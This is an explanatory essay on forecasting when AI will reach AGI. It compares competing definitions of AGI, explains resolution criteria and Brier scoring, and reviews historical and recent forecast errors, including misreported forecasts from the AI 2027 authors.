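# Forecasting when language models might reach AGI, and why confident single predictions are unreliable

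## What is being predicted when someone gives a date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. According to *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on how to define AGI, the term goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel spread it among computer scientists in the early 2000s. OpenAI's president says AGI has already arrived, while other forecasters expect it decades from now.

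In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the American policy research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over AGI dates to different definitions of AGI. They add that a substantial part remains even when definitions and information are the same, as when colleagues with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data. But nobody can tell how large that remaining disagreement is without knowing what event each date refers to.

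### How language models work

Most current predictions concern language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Many models also take in images and sound.

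The function has billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, engineers run the model over trillions of tokens from websites, books and computer code, and at each position they compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.7, and 1% gives 4.6. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The model learns a good deal of grammar, chemistry and arithmetic without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict text.

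A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Developers change this mainly with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests.

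Developers can get more out of a model after training it. They can use more computation on a question, either by having the model write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers or by running many attempts and choosing among them. They can also make the model an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input until the job is finished. These methods make AGI harder to date, because the same model may pass or fail a test depending on how much computation and which tools the testers allow.

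A language model can use whatever is in its current input, including notes that developers give it to reread, but its parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model itself retains nothing from a day's work. Some definitions of AGI treat this limitation as minor, while others treat it as disqualifying.

### Forecasts and oracle-style predictions

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by certain dates. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2050. The median date is the end of 2034, because the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The forecaster might give only a 5% chance that the event will happen during 2034, though the median is easily mistaken for a prediction that it will.

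The spread around the median is often more informative than the median. The forecasting website Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users. In February 2025, its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters and a median of April 2030. The combined forecast gave a one-in-four chance that the event would come by October 2026 and a one-in-four chance that it would come after April 2038, including a 1.7% chance that it would come after 2199. April 2038 is more than twice as far from the median as October 2026 is. Forecasts about AGI tend to be lopsided in this way because there is a limit to how soon it could arrive but almost none to how long it could be delayed.

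A forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is even more lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at this small research group that models AI progress, gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 for AI that can take over all of a leading laboratory's coding. Reporting this forecast only as "2032" would leave out the more than 50 years between his 50% and 90% dates. The group has since shortened its forecasts.

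Two other features of a forecast are easy to overlook. First, it can be conditional. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when human-level machines would arrive, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". Second, the probabilities need not reach 100% at any date. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the event never happens, the probability that it has happened by a given date never exceeds 80%. If that 20% were instead above 50%, the forecast would have no median date.

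An oracle-style prediction is a date or a yes-or-no answer that someone gives on authority alone. For example, a well-known executive might tell an interviewer, "AGI by 2029."

The executive has not said what would count as AGI, or how likely it is by 2029. The executive might privately put the probability at 95% or 55%, or might mean only that 2029 is the earliest year worth worrying about. "By 2029" could mean by the start of that year or by the end. No one has been chosen to judge whether the prediction came true, and there is no agreement on what evidence would settle it. The executive also set no conditions, so a war that cuts off the supply of chips, or a legal pause on training, could later serve as an excuse. Nor did the executive say anything about the years after 2029. Someone who is 60% sure of that date might put the other 40% in the early 2030s or in the next century, and a government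 would prepare quite differently for the two.

Above all, the executive's remark lacks resolution criteria, the written test that decides whether a predicted event has happened. Without them, no outcome would oblige the executive to admit a mistake, so the remark cannot count for or against the executive's record of accuracy. The executive may still be well informed, and may even turn out to be right.

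### What different people mean by AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to measure because "most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people work or the wages they earn, and these would give different answers. The charter sets no condition on cost, so a system that outperforms an accountant at fifty times the price would seem to qualify. It is unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Morris and colleagues suspect it does not, because OpenAI shut down its robotics research in 2021. They also object that some aspects of intelligence have no clear market price, and that an economic definition seems to require a system to be deployed before it can be called AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its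 mission* (2026), the company's April 2026 statement of principles gives AGI less prominence than the charter did.

The researchers who run the largest surveys of AI experts ask about two targets of their own instead of AGI. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people who work at it, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour is the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions leave out work for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The word "every" makes them far stricter than OpenAI's "most". A machine that beat people at 99% of tasks would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but neither of the survey definitions.

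The two survey targets look nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Yet the change in wording moved the survey's median date by 69 years, from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. They suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations", or that answering questions about particular jobs first, as the full-automation group did, shifts people's expectations.

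The same label can also be defined differently in different documents. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They then attach this description to the results of Grace and colleagues, whose respondents had read the much stricter version. A reader who sees "HLMI by 2047" in a summary therefore has to check the original question to find out what the respondents were predicting.

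In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with levels based on how well a system performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th, and an "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. A system at the top level outperforms everyone. The comparison group for each task is people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

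*Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging" AGI as of September 2023, so on its scale some kind of AGI had arrived three years before OpenAI's announcement. It judged "Competent AGI" the closest match for most earlier definitions, but placed OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional". If two people say "AGI" and each cites a respectable source, one could therefore mean the 50th percentile and the other the 99th. Placing a system on the scale without ambiguity requires a standard set of tests, which the paper acknowledges did not exist in 2023. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to supply some of the missing structure with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

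*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an actual examination. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or surpasses a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It tests ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Testers measure each domain with adapted human psychological tests. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI.

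GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities matter more than the total. Mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to 10, and on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while speed stayed at 3. Long-term memory storage stayed at 0 because the models' parameters are fixed after training.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the equal weighting because a plain average lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no lasting memory would score 90%, whereas the geometric mean of the same scores would be zero. This is a good objection to reading 57% as "a bit over halfway there". It is a weaker objection to the definition itself, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks everywhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which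 grades definitions of AGI against a list of criteria, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that their score does not directly predict automation. It measures the abilities of an educated person, which differ from the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

The Metaculus question, which Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote, has the most concrete criteria. A single unified system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions using suitable robotic hardware, score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad exam of academic knowledge, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Morris and colleagues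 and Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definitions, so AGI as they define it could arrive years before a robot could assemble the car. In other respects, the Metaculus criteria are easier to meet than most people's idea of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think that narrow, checkable criteria like these probably lead to earlier forecasts.

Metaculus also has a companion question about a "weakly general" system, with easier criteria. In October 2025, the forecast was October 2033 for Barnett's question and August 2027 for the companion. The two questions draw overlapping groups of forecasters, so the roughly six-year gap comes largely from the difference in criteria.

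Some forecasters predict when AI will automate AI research, on the theory that AI that can improve AI would soon lead to general ability. The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that can fully automate AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete. One way to check this is to ask whether a company would rather give up the AI or a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. Such a system might still be very bad at other work, such as tax law. The group calls the general case top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a much higher bar than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, a well-educated adult, who need not be an expert in anything.

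Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a still stricter standard. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says he wants all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "And I mean all", and complains that today's AI has a "goldfish brain". He proposes an "Einstein test" for AGI. As Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported it in February 2026, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an October article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, also dates the proposal to February but gives the cut-off as 1901 and the goal as Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on special relativity and the photoelectric effect.

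These tests differ because a library that stops in 1911 contains special relativity and Einstein's first steps towards the general theory, while one that stops in 1901 contains neither. Neither article specifies a pass mark, a number of permitted attempts or a judge. Running either test would also be difficult, since every current model has read about relativity many times. Someone would have to train a new one on old texts alone, and there is far less old text available. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis put AGI two to three years away in October 2026. His date therefore refers to a demanding test whose exact difficulty depends on which report one reads.

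| Target | Source | What a system must do | How one would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in the charter's sense | OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No test exists; someone would first have to list the work and decide how to weight it |
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | Compare quality and cost task by task; one exception is enough for a "no" |
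| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Compare occupation by occupation what developers could build, whether or not anyone uses it |
| Competent AGI | Morris and colleagues | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | A standard set of tests, which did not exist in 2023 |
| AGI score of 100% | Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | Adapted psychological tests, which anyone can give by hand |
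| First general AI system | Metaculus | Pass a long Turing test, two written exams and a model-building task, all in one system | Public test results, set against written criteria |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | Automate all of AI research and development | See whether a laboratory could do without its human researchers and lose no speed |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Contests with leading experts, field by field; no fixed list of fields |
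| Einstein test | Hassabis, in Asia Business Daily | Derive general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 | Train a model on old texts only, then let physicists judge the result |

Much of the variety in definitions of AGI comes from which human the machine has to match, whether an educated adult, the median practitioner, the best specialist in each field, or Einstein. A person with one settled view of where the technology is going could honestly give four different dates, one for each definition.

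### Capability, use and economic change

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a date can refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system and possibly without outsiders knowing. It is in operational use once companies have built it into widely used products and routines. It has begun to transform society once productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states measurably change.

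Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a system that does any desk job as well as a competent professional. An AI researcher who had predicted "AGI by 2030" is right. But hospitals wait for regulators and insurers, banks argue over who is liable for the system's mistakes, and most firms add it to procedures they designed around people. National statistics show no clear break in productivity until 2056, so an economist who had said that AI would not transform the economy before 2055 is also right. Their dates are 25 years apart, but they may not have disagreed, because the researcher was predicting what a system could do and the economist was predicting its effect on the economy.

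A lag of that size has happened before. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will necessarily be so slow, because software spreads over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption. So the gap between the researcher's date and the economist's could be 25 years or three, and forecasting it is separate from forecasting when the capability will exist.

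Most of the AGI definitions refer to the moment when the capability exists. Morris and colleagues insist on this, and Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The Metaculus question's title includes the words "publicly announced", so a system that a company keeps secret does not count. Forecasters who care about AI's economic effects often speak of "transformative AI", which the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

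Even people alert to the difference between these stages can confuse them. In the summary of their review, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey told respondents to ignore. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents made the same mistake. If so, part of the puzzling 69-year gap arises because some respondents gave dates for when machines could do the work, while others gave dates for when employers would let them.

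### Checking whether a claim can be resolved

A claim about AGI is resolvable if a stranger with no stake in it could settle it on the due date using only the claim's wording and evidence available to them. Four questions are usually enough to check this.

1. What would the stranger have to observe? A test score, a product on sale or a published statistic will do. "Truly general intelligence" will not.
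2. What is the last day that counts, and does a system that exists only inside a company count?
3. Who decides, and what happens if the evidence is disputed or nobody runs the test?
4. Did someone fix the criteria before the results came in? *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the ten-domain definition credit on this point, because nobody can drop an awkward domain after seeing a system's scores without openly declaring a revision.

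"AGI by 2029" fails all four. A version that passes might read: "I give a 40% chance that, by 31 December 2029, a system on public sale will score at least 95% on the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues, with no domain below 9 out of 10, when two research groups independent of its developer run the test. If their scores differ, the lower one counts. If fewer than two such groups have run it by then, the answer is no." The 40% is invented, like the executive. The forecast also leaves out jobs, scientific discovery and most of what makes people care about AGI. But in January 2030 its author and its critics would have to agree on whether the event had happened.

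## How earlier predictions turned out, and why confident dates fail

### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a probability, a defined event and a deadline, anyone can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happened and 1 if it did not, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 or 0.49. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by doing that.

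Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is lower, and so better, than any other answer would give. Rounding up to 100% sounds more decisive, and television interviewers and conference audiences tend to prefer it, but it worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

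The score on one forecast means little, since events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance will still fail to happen three times in ten. A few hundred forecasts are enough to check calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. But a calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts for being closer to 100% on rainy days and closer to 0% on dry ones.

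The executive who told an interviewer "AGI by 2029" never gave a probability. If the deadline passes without AGI, the score would be 0.90 for a probability of 95% and 0.30 for 55%. Without a definition of AGI, the forecast cannot be scored at all, because the outcome cannot be recorded as a 1 or a 0. A forecast with probabilities for several dates is much more useful, because each date is a separate yes-or-no question. Someone who gives 10% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2034 gets a first score in January 2029.

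### Dates from the first decades of AI

AI researchers began making dated predictions almost as soon as the field existed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1960 Simon said that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

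Muehlhauser (2016) found that some of these lines, which people often quote to show that AI experts are always too optimistic, are weaker in context. He tracked down the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so his 1960 remark may not have been about human-level AI. The most extreme quotation may be false. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it and later called it "made up". The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald.

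The statistician I. J. Good came closer to making real forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought likely but not certain. By 1970 he was predicting a more powerful "ultraintelligent" machine for about 1994, give or take ten years. Both ranges were much too narrow, but readers could see from them how wrong Good expected to be.

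The founders were not typical of their colleagues either. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked more than sixty British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at fifty years, longer than in almost every survey over the next four decades. Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

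The gap between what prominent people announced and what researchers said when asked has persisted. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, compares public statements with surveys of similar people and finds that the survey dates are about a decade later. People are more likely to volunteer a date if it is exciting. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such biases move the median of published predictions by less than ten years, a modest correction that applies to almost every date reported in newspapers.

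### Is AGI always twenty years away?

The joke that AGI is always twenty years away has some data behind it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor gave a probability. The dates often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. One explanation is that a date that far off makes the predictor's work seem important but can't be proved wrong until after the predictor retires. They found no support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their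 own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

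Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who made them. Of the dates from people working specifically on AGI, 54% were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's dates were more than 75 years ahead. The samples are tiny, but the groups do look different, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI were among the most optimistic. Sarma and colleagues were still repeating the original finding in 2026, ten years after the correction, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated it too.

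Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and inferred that current predictions were probably just as bad. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect. Suppose equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, three batches of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two batches of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. The failed predictions therefore skew toward short time horizons, even though people predicted the same way each time. If failed predictions and all predictions have the same distribution of time horizons, recent predictions must differ from older ones.

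The clustering survives in weaker form, with 36% of all the re-sorted dates between 10 and 25 years ahead. Even careful forecasters could produce this pattern. Someone who always thinks that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median date 20 years away, and could say "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 2010 without contradiction. But this would also mean that the forecaster had learned nothing from forty years of work on AI about how close AGI was, which is a better reason to distrust the number than the suspicion that people pick it to protect their careers.

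### Forecasts of recent progress

Better evidence comes from people who gave probabilities for defined events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve.

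Four of the results concerned AI benchmarks: two tests of mathematics, one of general academic knowledge and one of reading long texts. On all four, AI did better than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts 8.6%, for a score of 0.84.

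Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated green technology. They easily beat a sample of the educated public, but their typical member did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

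It is also unclear whether experts or superforecasters predict AI progress better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores. They guessed too low in the first contest and, after seeing its results, too low again in the follow-up for 2023. The AI experts in those contests guessed even lower than the forecasters, the reverse of the tournament result.

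In the widest recent comparison, the writer Benjamin Todd looked back over 18 months of forecasts (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders promised would arrive in six months took between six and 18 months.

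Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but AI still progressed faster than he predicted. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. The first was assuming a rate of progress between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when the faster one was right. The second was misjudging what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. If scores grow by a constant ratio, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score is weak evidence that a high one is far off.

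Forecasts about mathematics missed by even more. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

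Todd's ranking should be read with care because he chose which forecasts to compare and did not score them all on a common measure. More importantly, the boldest forecasters look best when progress is fast, whatever their judgement, just as pessimists looked best in the 1970s. Eighteen months of fast progress therefore cannot show whether a forecaster has good judgement or is always optimistic. The errors also varied by topic, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

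Some of the boldest forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its main authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. The figure depends on the method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and how they judged it, which very few people who give dates for AGI have done.

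| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | By 1967 | 1997 | Too early | Muehlhauser |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable power in 2024 (tournament experts, 2022) | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | Too optimistic | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
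| OpenAI valued at $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, 2025) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow | Todd |

Some forecasters left little room for surprise in their predictions about the programming test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters on the panel expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard version by 2030. AI had got most of the way to that score years before then.

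AI forecasts have missed in both directions. Simon and Minsky predicted dates that were too early, while the forecasts in Todd's figures were too late. Someone who had corrected for the optimism of the 1960s by adding decades to every date would have done very badly in 2025.

### Why experience does not make the dates better

Thirty years of experience in AI may not make someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it can be trusted only when the expert's surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters who predict rain find out the next day whether they were right, hundreds of times a year, but a researcher who has been predicting AGI since 1990 has never had a universally accepted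 result to learn from.

Armstrong and Sotala checked AGI prediction against a longer list of conditions from this research and found that it fails nearly all of them. The event is unique, experts disagree about what they are looking at, and much of the analysis is subjective. The one clear advantage is that people expect some errors. Researchers can improve their chances by breaking the problem into parts, building explicit models and making interim predictions they can check. But many of the predictions in the collection came with no reasoning except the predictor's feelings.

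Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later identified the superforecasters, studied experts who forecast without good feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. On average, they did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, and the most famous experts tended to be less accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises later research as also showing that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field.

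Expertise still helps. AI researchers know what current systems can do and which methods are failing, and in the 2022 tournament the benchmarks surprised them less than they surprised the generalists. But putting a probability on a date is a different skill from knowing how a system works, and a career in AI gives people less practice at it.

The vagueness of the event makes the feedback problem worse, because predictors can easily remember having been right when even researchers cannot agree on what they predicted. When AI Impacts went back over the collection of old predictions, its researchers recorded the year from which each predictor thought AI more likely than not, instead of Armstrong's single median year. Reading the same statements this way moved the median date from 2030 to 2037 and the average from 2046 to 2067. Someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and someone who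 says "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but AI Impacts notes that Armstrong's method could put their dates 50 years apart.

### Swings after each new model

Forecasts of AGI also move with the mood of the field. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, described the swings of 2025 in a podcast recorded that winter. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were so much better at mathematics and programming that many people in the industry brought their dates forward sharply. Over the following months it became clear that this skill did not carry over to messier jobs such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving the models more time to think, and developers could not keep increasing that time at the same rate without far more chips. By the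 end of the year many forecasters had moved their dates back again.

The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was July 2031 at the start of 2025, April 2030 in February 2025, and November 2033 about a year later. Then Anthropic and OpenAI both released much better coding models on the same day in early February 2026, and forecasts moved earlier again. Within weeks, 80,000 Hours had to add an update to its explanation of the changes, and judged that both swings had probably gone too far.

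Forecasts should change with new evidence, but repeated reversals are a sign that people are giving the latest release too much weight. A forecaster who suspects that this spring's excitement will fade by autumn should change their forecast less in spring. Meanwhile, the technology was improving fairly steadily. An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the models of late 2025 were right in the middle of that faster trend.

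Given what Todd found a year later, the pessimism of late 2025 looks like the worse of the two mistakes, at least for benchmarks and revenue. The pessimists were right about the technical limits on thinking time, but companies found enough small improvements elsewhere to make up for them. Someone who read only the best analysis of why one method was running out would have missed those improvements.

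### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about AGI can affect the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a description of a trend, but chip companies adopted it as a schedule because they expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

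A confident early date for AGI can also change when AGI arrives. It can attract investors, whose money buys chips that speed up research, or frighten a government into restricting training, which delays AGI. A confident late date might discourage investment and delay AGI, or make regulators complacent and so remove an obstacle. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether such a prediction was accurate or influenced the outcome. This is one reason to state a forecast's conditions. If a government restricts training and AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, "30% by 2030 if no government restricts training" is still a fair forecast, while "AGI by 2030" is wrong.

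### From a forecast to a headline

Some confident dates are attributed to forecasters who never gave them. In October 2026, the Auton AI News article *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The story is convenient for anyone who thinks the field has been overexcited.

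Kokotajlo's own figures do not match it. In his February 2026 post with Lifland, his median for AI that automates all coding is 2029, and he expects superintelligence about a year after that. Medians do not strictly add up, but this suggests a date around 2030. Lifland's median for automated coding was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Adding two years to his December forecast of mid-2032 gives 2034, so the report may have attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo.

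The headline's starting point was also wrong. Todd describes the scenario's 2027 date as a modal forecast, meaning the single most likely course of events, and when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the mode comes before the median. 80,000 Hours adds that when the authors published the scenario, they expected its superhuman programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than in the story. They later corrected their model and lengthened their forecasts, by one to two years according to 80,000 Hours, but the headline reported a seven-year change.

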